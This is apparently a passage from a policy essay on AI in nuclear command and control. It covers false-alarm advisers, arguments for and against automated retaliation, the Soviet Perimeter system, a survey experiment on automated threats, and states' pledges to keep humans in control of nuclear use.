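Sankaran proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that would look for evidence that an alarm is false and present it to leaders who fear an attack is under way. People have shown restraint without such help, but sometimes by luck. In 1983 the American general Leonard Perroots advised against raising readiness when Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

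This design is attractive because the algorithm never recommends a launch. If it mistakes a real attack for a false alarm, the leader may wait too long, but a country with surviving submarines can still retaliate. The training data are a serious weakness, however, because the algorithm could get a perfect score on past false alarms by calling every alarm false, and leaders would soon learn to ignore it.

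If the adviser were more selective, a leader could learn something both when it offered an innocent explanation and when it didn't. Suppose it finds a convincing innocent explanation for 90% of false alarms and, mistakenly, for 10% of real attacks. In the earlier crisis example, one sensor's alarm meant a 43% chance of attack. An innocent explanation from the adviser would lower that to about 8%, but the lack of one would raise it to about 87%. Even a machine that can only give reasons not to launch can therefore push a leader towards launching.

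An attacker could also exploit a machine built to reassure a leader. A government planning a first strike might launch when sunlight could mislead the other side's satellites, announce a research launch beforehand, or plant signs of a computer fault. The machine would then give the leader the innocent explanation the attacker had set up. This would be most dangerous for a state without submarines.

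Designers could make such deception harder by letting the adviser cite only facts that an officer can confirm through another channel, such as that a sensor is blank or that a test program is running on the warning computer. That would have helped in November 1979 and June 1980. In September 1983 the adviser would probably have found nothing to cite, because Petrov's crew had found no fault. Officers might then have taken the lack of a reported fault as a sign that the attack was real.

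## Is there a case for letting a machine decide anyway?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that the United States may need an automated system for nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones shorten the time between warning and impact, so a first strike could wreck the command system before a president could respond. Lowther and McGiffin wanted AI to detect the attack and carry out responses that leaders had chosen beforehand. Very few scholars agree with them, but several arguments support a similar conclusion.

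An enemy who strikes first may hope to kill the leaders or cut their communications. If retaliation no longer depends on the leaders' survival, killing them gains the enemy much less. The defending country could also become more patient, because a president who expects retaliation even after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

A machine also doesn't panic or tire, and it can process far more sensor data in a few minutes than a person can. In the ChinaTalk podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*, host Jordan Schneider compared the choice to taking a driverless taxi, which he now prefers to riding with an average human driver. He expected AI to do better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old" at much intelligence work within five or ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, thought that was probably right. But he said using nuclear weapons is a political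 decision, and that a government content to act on cold analysis could have handed its war plan to a computer long ago, without AI.

The last argument applies even if the machine has poor judgement. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can see that only one of them can still swerve. In the same way, a leader might make a nuclear threat believable by handing the launch decision to a machine.

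### Judging well and deterring well

Deterrence depends on what an enemy expects to happen after a real attack. A machine that launched at any sign of trouble would deter attacks very well, but it would also soon start a war by mistake. Evidence that automated threats frighten people therefore can't show that a system can tell an attack from a false alarm. An accurate system would also add no deterrence if the enemy doubted it was switched on.

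Automation may also add little deterrence where retaliation is already likely. Let r be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it, G the gain from an attack that goes unanswered, and L the loss if the victim retaliates. Attacking pays only if

r < G / (G + L)

If an attacker would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack, a chance of retaliation above 1 in 21, or about 5%, is enough to deter it. The chance is probably already far higher for a country with submarines at sea, and raising it from 90% to 99% would make no difference to deterrence.

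This calculation assumes that the attacker could otherwise have peace. A leader who believes that war is coming anyway will compare striking first with being struck, and might attack despite near-certain retaliation if a first strike would destroy enough of the other side's weapons. Automation guarantees that the launch order will go out, but it doesn't protect the weapons. To use them before they were destroyed, the machine would have to launch before the attack landed, which means relying on warning data again.

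Suppose, as in the earlier example, that attacks would come once in a thousand years without automation, and that automation halves that rate, preventing one attack every 2,000 years. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, automation does more harm than good once it adds more than one mistaken launch every 2,000 years. At 130 serious indications a year, that is one error in 260,000 indications, a rate too low to demonstrate from any operating record.

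### An experiment on members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one form of this threat, Putin would give the order, and in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real.

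Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support defying it. The table compares their answers for the automated threat with their answers for the threat that left the decision to Putin.

| Sample | Did nuclear use seem more likely? | Were people less willing to defy the threat? | Did an accident seem more likely? |
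|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No (39.1% against 38.5%) | Yes; support for defying it was about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

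The first study stressed that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two omitted that sentence because a real system might include an override. The members of parliament also read both forms of the threat in random order.

The results only partly fit the steering-wheel theory, which predicts that people will give way because they think a machine is more likely to fire. The members of parliament gave way more often to a machine even though they didn't think it was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates of whether a machine would fire, or may have thought that backing down from one would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference also represents only about ten politicians. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), reports that automated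 threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but doesn't mention this inconsistency.

The accident figures raise a further problem for the theory. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes them safer. The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 39% if NATO defied the automated threat and the chance of an accidental launch at 28% if it obeyed, a difference of 11 points. With Putin in control, the difference was 12 points. In the first public sample, automation raised both risks by about the same amount. So automation made the situation more frightening without giving people more reason to comply, unless they thought complying would persuade Putin to switch the system off.

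The experiment also tested an invader's threat, while Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Even scholars who doubt that nuclear threats usually work accept that a country might retaliate against such an attack, so automation can add less credibility there. Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", which could make nuclear use more likely. They advise preparing for adversaries who might be tempted to adopt them.

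### What Perimeter checked

The closest precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system often called Dead Hand. It could act only after the leadership had issued the preliminary command that came before any launch order. According to Podvig, a reserve command post then had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. Sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If the conditions were met, the post could launch command missiles that would send the launch order directly to the missile silos.

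Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode. They considered switching it on when tension was high and telling the adversary it was on, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The documents also indicate that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, although outsiders don't know how much freedom the reserve post's crew had.

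Perimeter's design avoids the hardest problem in this field. Sunlit clouds or a research rocket could not have satisfied its conditions, and recognising nuclear explosions doesn't require a learned system. A terrorist bomb during a communications failure might have satisfied them, but only if leaders had already issued the preliminary command. The Soviet Union apparently still kept a person in the system, even though this is the most defensible form of delegation.

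Perimeter can't show that automated threats deter, because Moscow did not try to explain the principles of its command system to Washington. It also doesn't show that other countries need such a system. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk that Russia has one because its leaders don't trust their people to fire. He thinks the United States would gain very little from one, since its crews train to carry out a valid order and it has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders.

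### Errors that nobody can undo

In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a country hit by a mistaken nuclear launch would not.

A defender of automation can fairly reply that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than people do, because people's mistakes are just as permanent. If the average estimate of Barrett and colleagues is right, and the United States and Russia share the risk equally, each country would launch by mistake about once in a hundred years, or once in 13,000 serious indications. But showing that a machine does better would take about 39,000 indications, or 300 years, without an error.

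Designers could also add a delay and a way to cancel the launch. This would suit a system meant to act only after the leaders are dead, because living leaders could always stop it. But it would ruin a threat that depends on giving up control, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because the enemy would expect the leader to cancel.

### Two machines facing each other

If both sides automate, each system may react to the other's reactions. Suppose side A's system answers any rise in side B's alert level with a rise 0.8 times as large, and B's system answers any rise in A's with one 1.5 times as large. Each full exchange then multiplies the rise by 1.2, so after ten exchanges it is about six times its original size. Side A could test its own system thoroughly and conclude that it calms a crisis. To discover the danger, A would also need to know how strongly B's system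 responds, which is secret.

People can also alarm each other, and a program can make this worse. The Soviet Union used a computer model called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, but fed it mostly data that confirmed what officials already believed about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to the Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983. A system that responds only to nuclear explosions would largely avoid reinforcing officials' fears in this way, but it could not protect weapons from the first strike.

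An automated system might even invite an attack if the enemy thought it could disable the system. In wargames run by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), many players who had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. Command systems run by people can also be hacked, but a successful hack would be more valuable if a machine made the launch decision.

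### Who would answer for it

Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a learned system causes harm that no one chose. The engineers didn't write the rule that produced the output, and no operator gave the order. *AI In The Line Of Fire* uses this problem to argue that humans must remain accountable for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, and for nuclear weapons they have a good case. A leader who switches on an automatic launch system knows that it may fire by mistake and is responsible for taking that risk, just as someone who sets a booby trap is responsible for harming whoever walks into it. But the leader would be responsible for a general policy. Nobody would have considered whether the evidence at the time justified killing these particular people, or been able to refuse. For this reason, Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz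 and Horowitz count among the more optimistic writers on nuclear AI, insist on a human decision, with "accountable humans" making the moral judgement.

### Retaliating without speed

Short warning times are a weaker argument for letting a machine decide when a country's weapons can survive an attack, because the country can retaliate hours later instead of deciding in minutes. Submarines are the usual example, but the Soviet Union planned to ride out an attack with land-based missiles. A high-level commission considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, and the government chose to build hardened silos and retaliate after an attack. In one later document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

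A country that fears losing its leaders can also delegate the launch decision to people. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others authority to launch in various circumstances. An officer might misuse that authority, but could also look for information that nobody had planned to give a machine.

The best reply is that submarines may not stay hidden. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably could erode confidence in retaliation. Of the two former officials on ChinaTalk, McGuire said the United States can't count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years, while Vaddi did not think the danger was close.

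If McGuire is right, a missed attack would be worse, and the threshold for launching would fall. But even if a missed attack became as bad as a mistaken launch, the threshold would be 50%, while in the earlier example a single alarm in calm times meant a 0.8% chance of attack. Losing the submarines would be a strong reason to buy mobile missiles or harder silos, but it would not make the warning more accurate.

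### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists promises by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use. The promises differ most on whether humans must also control the information behind a decision. The table includes the "Blueprint for Action", from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which covers human control of both the decision and the information.

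| State | Statement | Does it cover information and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, jointly with the United States) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons; endorsed the Blueprint | Yes, through the Blueprint |
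| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Not explicitly |
| India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) | No |

The American statement of May 2026 settles much of the doubt Saalman raised about whether the Trump administration still held to the 2022 policy. But it is slightly looser than the 2022 version, which required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The new statement omits those words.

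No pledge that covers information forbids a president from using AI advice. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says that "human in the loop" has historically meant that people check the warning information as well as decide whether to launch. A government could claim to meet that standard with one officer who approves all of the software's output.

Newer statements by the American and Chinese leaders are broader but vaguer. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In September the two governments had made a more practical agreement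 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

America's defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Vaddi reads this as requiring a human action at every level, including a commander in the field, which would go further than the pledges. But the provision is narrower than the pledges in that it covers only what happens after the president decides, and the same Congress encouraged the use of AI to combine sensor and intelligence data before that point. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI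 faster while keeping it controllable, and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control and prevent those systems from starting a launch decision on their own, but its resolution (80/23) is not binding. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal, but all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted their conference (95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026)).

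### Making the promises checkable

The pledges use terms that governments have not defined. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about what states mean even by "human control". Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements on the correct, though perhaps convenient, ground that the term has no clear legal definition.

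*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that AI-based warning software have no physical connection to launch authority. Automated "firebreaks" would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Governments would not use AI to select nuclear targets and would report regularly to an international group of experts. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) also proposes independent audits.

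Inspectors could more easily check that no cable connects two systems than check how a neural network behaves, but they would have to enter some of the most secret buildings in the world, and a government could reconnect the systems after they left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore recommends that states limit themselves without waiting for a verifiable treaty. This is realistic because a government has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch.

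*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a more hopeful case for agreements. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, and that governments could refer to commercial testing standards, which are already partly public. It also notes that governments have readily disavowed AI launch decisions but have made no formal commitment to renounce them.

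A ban on automated threats would be partly self-enforcing, because a state has to announce such a threat for it to deter anyone. A state could still build an automatic system in secret to guarantee its revenge. Rules about advice would be harder to check than bans on threats or secret systems, because software that summarises intelligence for a president needs no connection to the missiles and outsiders cannot observe it.
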